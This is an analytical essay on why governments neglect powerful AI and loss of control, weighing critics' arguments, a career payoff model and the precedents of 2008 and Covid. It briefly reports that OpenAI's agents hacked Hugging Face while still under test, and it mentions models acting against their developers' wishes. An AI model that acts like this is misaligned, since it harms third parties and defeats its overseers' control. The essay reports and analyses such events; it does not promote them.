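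The second part of their case is that people can keep control of AI as it improves. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, a very capable system is dangerous only if it gains power, and people can prevent that with audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and strict limits on what a system can access. They also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people. From this they derive two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

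Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that preparing for superintelligence could do harm. Out of fear, governments might restrict the most capable models to a few closely supervised companies. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, those restrictions would have reduced competition and left much of society dependent on a handful of models with the same weaknesses. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit damage wherever it comes from. Some of the measures they recommend, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not they are right about AI. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

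The essay is a considered rejection, with reasons, predictions and a plan in case it is wrong. It has also reached an official audience, since Narayanan prepared slides on it for a World Bank conference. It explicitly leaves out military AI, which is a large gap for governments. A minister who followed its advice would still have a good deal to do, so the Delhi declaration, which didn't contain the word "risk", can't be explained as an application of that advice.

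A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, draws another implication, that anything governments do now to prepare for superintelligence will turn out to have addressed the wrong problem. That is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules for systems nobody has built, but a weak one against hiring people who understand AI, since that takes years and would be useful in any case.

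#### AlgorithmWatch and Brookings

Other critics object less to the forecasts than to the way people reason from them. A 2025 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* called AGI an illusion. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously but don't want AGI to be the focus of policy. They make three objections:

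- People treat AGI as inevitable, so it becomes a fixed constraint on policy when it should be an outcome that policy can promote or avoid.
- Estimates of the chance of extinction are personal judgments. Multiplying even a 1 percent chance by countless future lives makes every present concern look trivial.
- Because everybody opposes extinction, concentrating on it seems neutral, but it draws attention away from disputes over rights and corporate power.

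The second objection works against people who rest their case on the far future, but not against someone like Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk covers only the next decade. His estimate is a personal judgment too, but if it is even roughly right, protecting people already alive is reason enough to act. The first objection is sound, and some of those most worried about superintelligence share it. A bill to ban superintelligence makes sense only if governments can prevent it from being built.

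Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts more of the argument for concern. It calls alignment a major unsolved problem and says protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence. But it calls the prospect remote, and it welcomes the Paris summit's turn away from existential risk because more urgent harms need the time and money.

#### What the AAAI survey asked

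Brookings supports its view with a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. People sometimes cite this result as showing that most researchers doubt AGI is near, but the question was about current approaches, not about when AGI might arrive.

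The question is about a method and doesn't mention a date, so a researcher who expected a new technique to produce AGI by 2028 would have given the same answer as one who thought AGI impossible. "Current" also meant the approaches in use by early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report's researchers thought that AI systems at that time struggled with long-term planning and could not learn continuously.

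The sample is another reason for caution. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67 percent of respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. Academics have less reason to exaggerate progress, but they also see less of the leading companies' unreleased work. The survey also found that 77 percent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, but this result is about what researchers want rather than what they expect.

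### Which premises the results of 2026 have overtaken

Brookings' forecast has proved the least accurate. Brookings said that simply training larger models had "hit a wall", that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code, doing a growing share of their research and solving famous open problems in mathematics. Brookings had advised putting other harms first because it believed there was "plenty of time" to work on alignment. Without that time, the same reasoning supports developing the protective measures it advised postponing.

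Narayanan and Kapoor's case has held up better because it doesn't depend on slow technical progress. They say their argument about economic effects applies even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. They were also annoyed when people adopted their view for bad reasons. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it "strange" that disappointment with GPT-5 brought them new readers, and ask how reliable anyone's evidence can be if one product changes their mind. The same question applies to Sriram Krishnan's reaction to GPT-5.

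The economic evidence still mostly supports them. In May 2026 they replied to an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. Thompson disagreed with them about risk but agreed about jobs. According to their summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, his evidence was that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had looked vulnerable.

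Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it has held up less well. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly tries to steal them, and its owners shut it down and redesign it long before they would trust it with anything important. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that OpenAI regained control and that early failures of this kind lead developers to improve their safeguards, though waiting to deploy the agents more widely would not have protected Hugging Face.

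In the May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organizational change to do harm. Neither would a model acting against its developer's wishes, which limits how reassuring slow adoption can be. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to a similar inference of theirs, that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually.

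Their argument about policy is stronger. They wrote in May that freely available models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access could delay the spread of capable AI by only a few months. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. No one has found a reliable way to calculate the chance of extinction, either. A government can therefore still have good reasons to reject a licensing system, though it can no longer argue that capable AI is decades away.

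### Short terms, crowded agendas and no owner

An official can fully believe a briefing on loss of control and still have no reason to act on it. Segerie says that nobody prioritizes a problem they expect to arrive after they have left office. He expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's top aide, who has plenty of other work. Even if the aide is persuaded, an election may remove them, and the work then has to start again with their successor.

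Voters add little pressure. Segerie notes that only about 1 percent of Americans told Gallup that AI was the country's most important problem, and that a February 2025 Pew survey did not include AI among its 24 problems. In Europe, governments worried about falling behind economically and were suspicious of new regulation.

The best evidence for this explanation is that governments also neglect measures that hardly anyone disputes, and disbelief in superintelligence can't explain that neglect. Experts have recommended for years that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the Trump administration mentioned this safeguard in its AI Action Plan, but Segerie points out that it was still not mandatory in mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their opponents on AI transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet in May they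 had seen no concrete federal action on any of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame a political system that offers too many chances to block a decision. Resilience needs legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and help for thousands of hospitals, schools and small businesses. Executive orders aimed at a few AI companies are much easier, which may be why presidents keep issuing them.

Whether an agency is responsible for a risk also affects how it responds. The agencies that reacted to Mythos within days were already responsible for banks and computer security, but no ministry was responsible for loss of control. Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial exception, and the United States had nothing similar until Trump's task force took up the subject in October 2026.

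Incentives, however, explain inaction better than they explain silence. Mentioning loss of control in a G7 declaration would have taken far less time and money than regulating it. Short terms in office also explain less each year. The date Amodei forecast at Davos falls within the terms of many officials now serving. Any of them who still treat powerful AI as a problem for their successors must either doubt that forecast or not have heard it.

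### How to tell the explanations apart

Any of these explanations could account for a public record that never mentions powerful AI. An anonymous survey could distinguish between them by asking officials to summarize the argument for concern, whether they accept it, and what they think would happen to them if they repeated it in public.

| Explanation | What would support it | Where it fits best |
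|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Officials can't summarize the argument, and many change their minds after hearing it | Legislators and their staff, especially before the incidents of 2026 |
| Self-censorship | People are more worried in anonymous answers than in public ones | Think tanks and campaign groups that address international bodies |
| Considered rejection | People can summarize the argument, explain why they reject it and name evidence that would change their minds | The 2016 White House report, the House of Lords committee and academic critics |
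| Institutional incentives | Officials accept the argument, but also neglect safeguards that nobody disputes | The US Congress, and the G7 on action more than on wording |

One explanation can also lead to another. If a think tank leaves extinction out of its submission, an official who reads it doesn't learn that the think tank's staff are worried. A colleague who does know may see no bill worth supporting. The survey would therefore be more useful if researchers repeated it after a briefing. Officials who hadn't known should change their answers, while those with considered objections should mostly keep theirs. Segerie has suggested anonymous joint statements for civil servants and AI company staff, which would test for self-censorship but not for the other explanations.

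The delegates Dean Ball met in Delhi don't fit any row of the table well. They said they set powerful AI aside because progress was slowing, but by Ball's account they hadn't examined that claim. Some may have picked it up from experts who had. Brookings published a reasoned version in July 2025, seven months before the summit, and a delegate who had heard only the conclusion could not have known when it stopped being true.

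## Whether neglect will cost established elites their influence

By the end of 2026, the delegates in Delhi who had said AI progress was slowing were clearly wrong. If established elites lose influence by neglecting powerful AI, people who made mistakes like theirs will lose some of their say in policy. Several writers come close to making this prediction, but few state it outright.

The clearest claim that neglecting AI will cost a group influence is about the left. Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future, and that within a decade it would see this as "a generational mistake". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes him and gives his reason, that whoever gets to a big problem first "gets to set all the rules for discussion and debate". Achiam's employer stood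 to gain if people took AI more seriously. The left is also not the same group as established elites, since it includes podcast hosts with no say in policy and excludes conservative ministers. Transformer's writer thought left-leaning politicians were more alert to AI than left-leaning intellectuals. If so, the people with the most influence to lose were neglecting AI less.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supports only part of the claim that neglect will cost established elites their influence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was coming, and that he could already name "the list of people that will matter". He said he was at most one acquaintance away from everyone who might plausibly run a government AGI project. Most ministers and professors are presumably not on his list. But he expected this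 small group to matter for only a few years. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. If so, officials who ignored powerful AI in 2024 could still end up running the government's project.

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, described a much larger loss in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He could imagine AI doing most of the mental work that occupies people in "elite cities like Washington", while a few people at the top of government had "weird political fights with one another". He didn't attribute the loss to a failure to prepare.

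Anton Leicht, Ball's co-author on the Delhi report, argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that the main conflict in AI policy is between people who take AI seriously and people who don't. He doesn't predict that the second group will lose its posts, so the full claim about influence has to be put together from several people's arguments.

### Four ways to lose influence

#### Early planners take the posts

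A government that starts paying attention to AI late needs a plan within weeks, so it adopts one that somebody has already written and hires the author, whose assumptions then end up in the rules. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this. Leicht advises people who know AI well to seek government jobs. He thinks being early "matters a great deal" in the debate about AI and employment, because the first sound proposals can head off worse ones.

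Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb as his precedent. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb was possible long before most of his colleagues did, and he drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Officials formed a committee and, after months of delay, provided about $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research. For much of 1941 they ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, then began a full-scale effort that December.

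Foreseeing the bomb early gave Szilard almost no say in what happened to it, however. The army put the project under Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been overseeing the construction of the Pentagon. Groves distrusted Szilard and had him followed. In July 1945 Szilard organized a petition to restrain the use of the bomb, but it never reached President Truman. Physicists as a profession did gain a lasting place in government.

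The Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto thought that history was largely a circulation of elites, in which a governing class survives by admitting capable outsiders and falls when it stops. A ministry that overlooked powerful AI could therefore recover by hiring people who had not, and its minister might stay in office. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a harsher outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break and a new elite emerges. He treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme possibility.

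#### Experts who were wrong lose credibility

Suppose an expert says that powerful AI is fantasy, but it then arrives and people stop asking for the expert's opinion. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, those people have discovered that the expert's authority was false.

Discrediting people for what they said about AI requires a statement clear enough to be wrong. The magazine *n+1* made one in the fall of 2025, when it predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Three much better models came out within weeks. But most of the officials discussed here said nothing about powerful AI, so it is hard to embarrass them with their past statements.

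Some positions would also survive any amount of progress in AI. The linguist Emily Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning. Transformer's writer points out that no improvement in what models can do would count against this claim, because it is about what meaning is. The people who risk losing influence are those who mistook her argument for a forecast of what AI could do and repeated it as one.

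#### Decisions move to people who understand the systems

Suppose a benefits agency starts using AI to sort applications. A few staff learn which details change the result and how to adjust the categories. Senior officials still sign the decisions, but they can no longer tell when a category is unfair. The staff who can tell have gained influence, though their formal positions haven't changed.

Grain grading, a much older technology, had a similar effect in nineteenth-century Chicago, as the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi recount in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). Merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain for the batch to qualify for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed, but they had trouble organizing against a system that looked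 technical and was rigged in ways they found hard to explain.

A similar gap may exist in American politics. Transformer cites figures from the American Association of Political Consultants showing that 44 percent of Republican consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. The figures measure how often consultants use AI, not how well they understand it, and Democrats could close the gap in a few months.

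Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that understanding the software will be enough. Chinese leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate those statistics. If the leaders asked a language model to assess the officials, the officials could have their staff write documents to influence its reports. A provincial official who knew little about AI might then gain influence by knowing which documents the model would read.

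This route to losing influence has less to do with powerful AI than it first appears. Officials can become very good at using AI while thinking AGI is nonsense, and people who have expected AGI for years may never have used AI for government work such as processing benefits claims.

#### AI devalues expert work

Experts have influence partly because their skills are scarce and hard to buy. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* shows how hard it is to turn money into top talent by comparing two rocket companies. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history. It now has 11,000 employees to SpaceX's 13,000, but SpaceX has dominated it. If AI could do the work of the best engineers, lawyers and economists, anyone with enough money could buy that work by the hour.

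Governments would then have less need for experts, and perhaps for citizens too. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this the intelligence curse in 2025, after the resource curse. A state funded by oil depends less on its people's work and taxes, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. AI could have the same effect on any state that got its revenue from automated companies.

Established elites could lose their influence without any AI system rebelling. Some researchers expect people to be disempowered gradually, losing their economic role first. Those who own the automated economy would then have more sway over culture and politics, and would use it to make further automation easier. Each step may look sensible to the people who approve it, but the loss of influence could become irreversible.

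Foreseeing powerful AI gives an expert little protection against losing work to it. A labor economist who predicted it in 2015 would lose the same consulting work as a colleague who dismissed the prediction. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the researcher Rose Hadshar, reports that almost everyone would lose if AI concentrated power in a tiny group, including some current elites and people at AI companies that had fallen behind. Ball expects some people to keep an income because the law requires a human, for example to appear in court as a lawyer. Others would live off what they own. Foresight can make someone rich if they invest on the basis of it, and Aschenbrenner says he did well by betting heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023. An official who expected AGI but bought no shares would lose the job without having made that money.

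### When speaking up pays

A simple model shows how large the penalty for silence would have to be. Suppose an official in 2024 is deciding whether to say publicly that the government should plan for powerful AI. The official thinks there is a probability *p* that it will arrive while people still remember who said what.

- Speaking up brings a gain *g* if powerful AI arrives, such as a promotion or a larger audience.
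- Speaking up costs *c* if it doesn't arrive, because colleagues remember the official as a crank.
- Staying silent costs *h* if it arrives and nothing if it doesn't.

On average, speaking up is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and silence is worth −*ph*. Speaking up is therefore better when

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c* + *h*).

With invented values of *c* = 3 and *g* = 2, the threshold depends on *h* as follows.

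| Cost of having stayed silent (*h*) | Probability above which speaking up pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.1 |

An official who puts the chance at 40 percent can expect to lose 1.0 by speaking up, since 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0. If *h* is 1, the expected loss from staying silent is only 0.4, so the official says nothing. If *h* is 5, that loss rises to 2.0 and the official should speak. Someone who thinks the chance is only 10 percent would need to expect a penalty *h* of more than 25 to speak up, which is over eight times the loss from looking like a crank.

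Making the subject respectable can do more than raising the penalty for ignoring it. If *c* falls from 3 to 1 while *h* stays at 1, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25, which is lower than if *h* rose to 5 and *c* stayed at 3. This may partly explain why more legislators spoke up after the incidents of 2026, when warnings about AI sounded less strange.

Being wrong can also do more harm than damaging a career. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he would bet in financial markets on his expectations about AI, but that being 60 or 70 percent confident was not enough to recommend policies that affect many people. If he counts the harm a mistaken policy would do to others, *c* might be 9, and with *g* = 2 and *h* = 1 the threshold would be 0.75.

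The model also separates the effects of neglect from the effects of AI. Suppose AI devalues expert work, so that every expert loses 10 whether or not they spoke up. Both options become worse by 10*p*, so the threshold stays the same. Experts could lose most of their influence this way even if neglect played no part. The influence claim is about *g* and *h*, which together make up the difference between experts who spoke up and those who didn't.

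One version of the claim still holds despite this objection. If enough officials had prepared, they might have passed laws that kept people in important roles. If so, neglect would have greatly harmed elites as a group. But a single official could hardly have changed the outcome by speaking up, and would have borne *c* alone if the warning proved wrong. Each official might therefore sensibly stay silent, even though all of them would be better off if they all spoke.

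If *h* is large, it is also odd that officials stay silent, because their careers depend on judging what will damage a reputation. With *h* at 5, an official who understands the stakes and still says nothing must think that powerful AI has less than a 30 percent chance of arriving in time to matter. The influence claim is therefore true only if many officials have underestimated either the technology or the penalty. Ignorance of the argument would explain why they underestimated the technology. They are less likely to have underestimated the penalty, because they know their own profession well, and they may be right that it rarely punishes anyone for missing what everyone else missed.

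### Being wrong together

In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model of reputational herding that explains why *h* might be small. In their model, some managers receive useful information about an investment and others receive noise. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who received which. The managers with useful information tend to agree because they observe the same facts, while the others agree only by chance. An employer who sees a manager break with colleagues will therefore suspect that the manager received noise.

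The second manager to decide has a reason to copy the first, even when their own information points to a different choice. If the investment fails for both, the employer is likely to blame bad luck, since good managers can all be misled by the same facts.

An economics ministry could work the same way. If every other ministry in Europe had also assumed slow progress in AI, its chief economist could say that nobody could have known. The economist would lose that excuse if the finance ministry next door had published a careful plan for powerful AI. *h* might be 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second.

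How well herding protects elites also depends on whether the people judging them come from the same circles. If a minister compares the chief economist only with other government economists, the economist's failure will look like a normal mistake. But a minister who has started listening to forecasters and AI researchers may notice that plenty of people knew what the economist missed. Neglect will therefore cost elites influence only if some people inside those circles visibly dissent or people from outside start judging them.

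#### The financial crisis of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a good test, because most economists and regulators missed it and the damage was enormous. In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said he did not expect trouble in subprime mortgages to spread significantly to the rest of the economy. The Senate confirmed him for a second term in 2010, by 70 votes to 30, and he won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York branch of the Federal Reserve before the crisis, became Treasury secretary. Lawrence Summers, who dismissed a warning about financial risk from the economist Raghuram Rajan in 2005, was President Obama's chief economic adviser four years later.

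Rajan also did well, becoming governor of India's central bank in 2013. In the model's terms, *g* was positive for him, but *h* was close to zero for the people who had ignored him.

These are famous cases, and people who disappeared from public life are harder to find. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Do labor markets discipline?*, studied a larger group. They found that senior bankers who had worked on securities made from home loans were about as likely as similar employees elsewhere in the same banks to keep their jobs, win promotion and get offers from other firms. Even those who had signed the deals with the highest losses, or deals that ended in lawsuits, suffered no measurable harm to their careers.

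This suggests a very low *h*, though for a different profession and a slightly different failing, since some of these bankers may have known the loans were bad and sold them anyway. The comparison was also between people in the same banks, so it would miss any penalty that fell on everyone who worked there. Economists as a profession may likewise have lost public trust, even if few of them lost their jobs.

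The chief executives of Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, Stan O'Neal and Charles Prince, both lost their jobs in late 2007 after their firms announced huge losses. Nearly every bank had made similar bets, but shareholders could see exactly how much money each chief executive's bets had lost. When a government adviser dismisses AGI, people can rarely measure any resulting loss.

Powerful AI might make being discredited more damaging in one respect. A banker with a bad record can recover if other firms are short of staff. If AI were already reducing the demand for experts, a discredited expert would have fewer other jobs to move to.

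#### Early 2020

Covid came on faster. Aschenbrenner remembers despairing in late February and early March 2020, when the spread of the disease seemed obvious to him but the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows.

Officials who had been reassuring about Covid-19 mostly kept their positions. Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease expert, said in January and February 2020 that the risk to Americans was low, while warning that this could change. He kept his post until the end of 2022 and also became President Biden's chief medical adviser. In Britain, a parliamentary report in October 2021 called the early response one of the most important public health failures in the country's history, and found signs of groupthink among ministers and their scientific advisers. Patrick Vallance, who was chief scientific adviser during that response, became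 science minister in 2024.

Being right early helped people less reliably. On February 25, 2020, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told reporters that disruption to daily life might be severe. Stock prices fell and President Trump was reportedly furious. She soon stopped appearing at public briefings and left the agency the following year. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who also urged Americans to prepare that February, later became a *New York Times* columnist. Tufekci had no superiors whom her warning could embarrass, which suggests that *g* may be larger for people outside government.

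Fauci and Vallance both changed their advice within weeks, and governments needed people who understood epidemics more than ever. Experts who were slow to recognize the danger were still the best available, and much the same was true of central bankers in 2008. These cases are not a proper sample, and politicians are harder to judge because voters had many other reasons to keep or remove them. But both crises suggest that *h* for officials and advisers is nearer to 1 than to 5. On the invented numbers above, keeping quiet was probably the right career choice for someone who gave powerful AI a 40 percent chance.

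### Adopting the subject late

If the penalty for having been wrong is small, elites can simply change their minds once the evidence is overwhelming. Aschenbrenner recalls that during Covid, the country shut down and Congress spent trillions of dollars within a few weeks. He called the response late, crude and blunt, but the same Congress and agencies carried it out. He expected something similar with AI.

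Ball argues that democratic government is supposed to react rather than act first. He told 80,000 Hours that the public is meant to have an impulse and the government to respond to it, though he makes exceptions for well-defined dangers such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption. He opposed California's first major bill on frontier AI in 2024, then supported its milder successor in 2025, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model had shown him how quickly capabilities were about to rise. He worked in the White House between the two bills, so waiting had not lost him much influence. However, he had taken powerful AI seriously all along, so his case is evidence that people can delay regulation without losing much influence, but not that they can do the same while dismissing the subject.

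Transformer asked several people whether the left could still catch up. Ball, who doesn't think AI poses a strong risk to civilization, said "there'll always be time". Zvi Mowshowitz, who does, also said it wasn't too late. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was more concerned and described "potentially a narrowing window".

Leicht's argument helps explain why they can disagree. He expects at least some years between the widespread use of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, and he thinks most detailed policies for superintelligence written before then will miss the point. On that view, a minister who ignores such proposals until AGI arrives loses very little. But Leicht also thinks governments need people who understand AI before the disruption starts. Once it has, officials will hear warnings about jobs, wars and much else, and may not be able to tell which ones matter.

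A minister can change their mind quickly, but hiring and training people who can test AI systems takes years. Established elites who take powerful AI seriously late will therefore lose little influence if they still have several years to hire, but a lot if they have only a few months, as might happen if AI systems took over most AI research. Leicht says his argument doesn't apply to progress that fast.

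So far, early believers in powerful AI have predicted the technology better than the politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. In late 2026, the leading AI companies had not merged into a government project, and the chair of the federal task force on AI was best known as a lawyer and financial regulator. Some officials expected that they could wait to take up AI until they had to and still stay in charge, and they have not yet been proved wrong.

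### Farrell's objections to preparing for AGI

Farrell thinks that preparing for AGI can itself do damage. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, he describes a conversation with someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's 2025 campaign of cuts to the US government. When Farrell suggested that removing the government's decision-making capacity would weaken the country, the person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, "so what?", since AGI would arrive by late 2026. Farrell thinks this reply follows naturally from expecting AGI soon, because agencies that fund human scientists look obsolete if a data center will shortly contain the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

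If he is right, some experts lost their posts because other people took powerful AI seriously, and their own views on AGI made no difference. A biologist at a federal agency could have lost their job even after reading every forecast. This is close to the opposite of the claim that established elites will lose influence because they neglect powerful AI.

There is little evidence that belief in AGI caused the cuts, as Farrell partly concedes. He and Shalizi write that the cuts had many overlapping causes. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post for his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell adds that he would be startled if Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading the online manifestos behind some of these ideas. Republicans had wanted a smaller federal government long before people in Washington talked about AGI.

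Expecting AGI also doesn't commit anyone to dismantling agencies. Leicht expects it and wants governments to understand AI better. Britain took the prospect seriously in 2023 and hired people to test models. The forecast that Farrell heard has held up better than the plan that went with it. By late 2026, AI could do much expert work, but members of Congress were asking for more government staff who could check what the models were doing.

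Farrell and Shalizi's other objection suggests that AI may devalue official expertise less than Ball expects. Ball hopes that governments will automate what he calls "the massive technocracy" and leave people to make political decisions at the top, perhaps with a federal workforce closer to its eighteenth-century size of about 1,000. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials make political decisions at every level. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. The War Production Board later had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. No formula can determine how much of one goal to give up for the other, and Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off".

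AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 don't answer this, because nobody can check whether a relief program struck the right balance the way they can check a proof. But experts could lose influence even if Farrell and Shalizi are right. A president may prefer a model with poor judgment that follows orders to a civil servant with good judgment who objects. Before he joined the White House, Ball wrote that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. He noted "with interest" that this was happening just as Republicans were arguing for a president with absolute control of the executive branch.

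## Whether talk of powerful AI hands influence to AI companies

Farrell's worry about DOGE is part of a broader objection. Several critics argue that politicians and journalists already hear a great deal about powerful AI, and that this gives the companies building it more authority. If they are right, a minister who takes the forecasts seriously could lose influence, because the obvious people to consult about superintelligence work at the companies trying to build it.

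### What the critics argue

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's power, argued in 2025 that talk of powerful AI gives AI companies influence. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that people put it ahead of everything else. As an example, it cited Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centers because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. The argument is very hard to answer because nobody has to explain how AGI would solve it.

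AI Now thinks talk of AGI benefits AI companies in two ways. Investors keep paying for chips and data centers as long as AGI seems close, which favors the few companies that already have them. Officials also start treating AI developers as experts in fields the developers know little about, while nurses, parents and office workers have to accept whatever changes follow. In one case, researchers announced that an automated laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials, and two materials chemists then criticized the researchers for missing systematic errors.

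AI Now supported its doubts about AGI with another answer from the AAAI survey, in which 84 percent of respondents thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient to achieve AGI. The 2026 results have weakened that evidence, but the argument about who benefits doesn't depend on it, because AI Now expects the same companies to become even more powerful if AGI arrives.

James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025) that company heads who predict catastrophe make themselves look like reluctant guardians of humanity, who need enormous amounts of capital, little regulation and control over the important decisions. He also argues that fear of superintelligence spread because a rich movement, effective altruism, paid for it, and that experts never broadly agreed on it. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can by careful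 calculation. They funded AI safety research and took jobs in government.

O'Sullivan's best evidence about motives is the fight over OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman over concerns about his candor, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies abandon talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit. But Microsoft got what it wanted because it supplied OpenAI's money and computing power, without needing to mention superintelligence.

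His evidence about regulation is weaker. He complains that President Biden's executive order put its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models, but he also says these companies talk about superintelligence to avoid regulation. If so, the tactic seems to have backfired. He could reply that the order largely did not address workplace surveillance. Yet he also proposes making developers prove that a system is safe before release and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, and many people who fear superintelligence want both.

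Geoff Mulgan, who used to run Tony Blair's policy unit, argues in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that AI companies have to tell investors their technology will transform the world, but if it will, private companies are not the right ones to guide it. He thinks they deal with this contradiction through seven deliberate moves. Only some of the moves require anyone to talk about powerful AI.

| Move | What Mulgan says companies do | Does it need talk of powerful AI? |
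|---|---|---|
| Distract | Promote ethics centers and model testing as alternatives to laws | Partly |
| Amplify | Issue vague statements about existential risk every few years | Yes |
| Mystify | Describe AI as something magical that will solve everything | Yes |
| Feint | Call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private | No |
| Co-opt | Place their own people in key positions in Washington, Brussels and London | No |
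| Threaten | Warn governments that investment will go elsewhere | No |
| Block | Oppose new institutions that could challenge them | No |

The last four are ordinary lobbying methods that an oil company could also use. Mulgan's figures measure this kind of lobbying: around 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington, nearly 90 federal lobbyists each for Alphabet and Meta, and more than $40 million in federal lobbying by the industry in the first half of 2026. They don't show that statements about extinction helped AI companies gain influence.

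His main example of "amplify" is an open letter that followed a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis attended, but so did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who weren't running AI companies. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute later published the call to ban superintelligence, so he is unlikely to have been part of a plan to protect the industry.

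In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) objects that people in Washington and Brussels treat it as settled that AI will transform work, the economy and world politics, but won't discuss the stranger beliefs behind some of the forecasts. These include the beliefs that people will upload their minds to computers and that "posthumans" will succeed humanity. According to her, junior policy staff see that nobody senior raises these beliefs and assume they can't matter. She admits that she also thought them a waste of time until 2025.

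She points out that a lot of money now depends on such ideas. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, its pitch relied heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence was near. Three months later the company was worth more than $2 trillion. This is good evidence that companies use forecasts of AGI to raise money. But SpaceX also has rockets and satellites, and nobody knows how much of its value came from the forecast.

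Maréchal's complaint resembles the claim that powerful AI is excluded from mainstream policy discussion. She says the beliefs are too bizarre for "polite company", and Dean Ball said nearly the same about powerful AI after the Delhi summit. Both could be right if officials accept that AI will change everything but avoid asking whether people can control it or what some of its builders hope will replace humanity. But Maréchal describes AGI as sentient and omnipotent, which is far more than most forecasters mean by the term. An official can expect AI to do most office work without believing it will be sentient or omnipotent.

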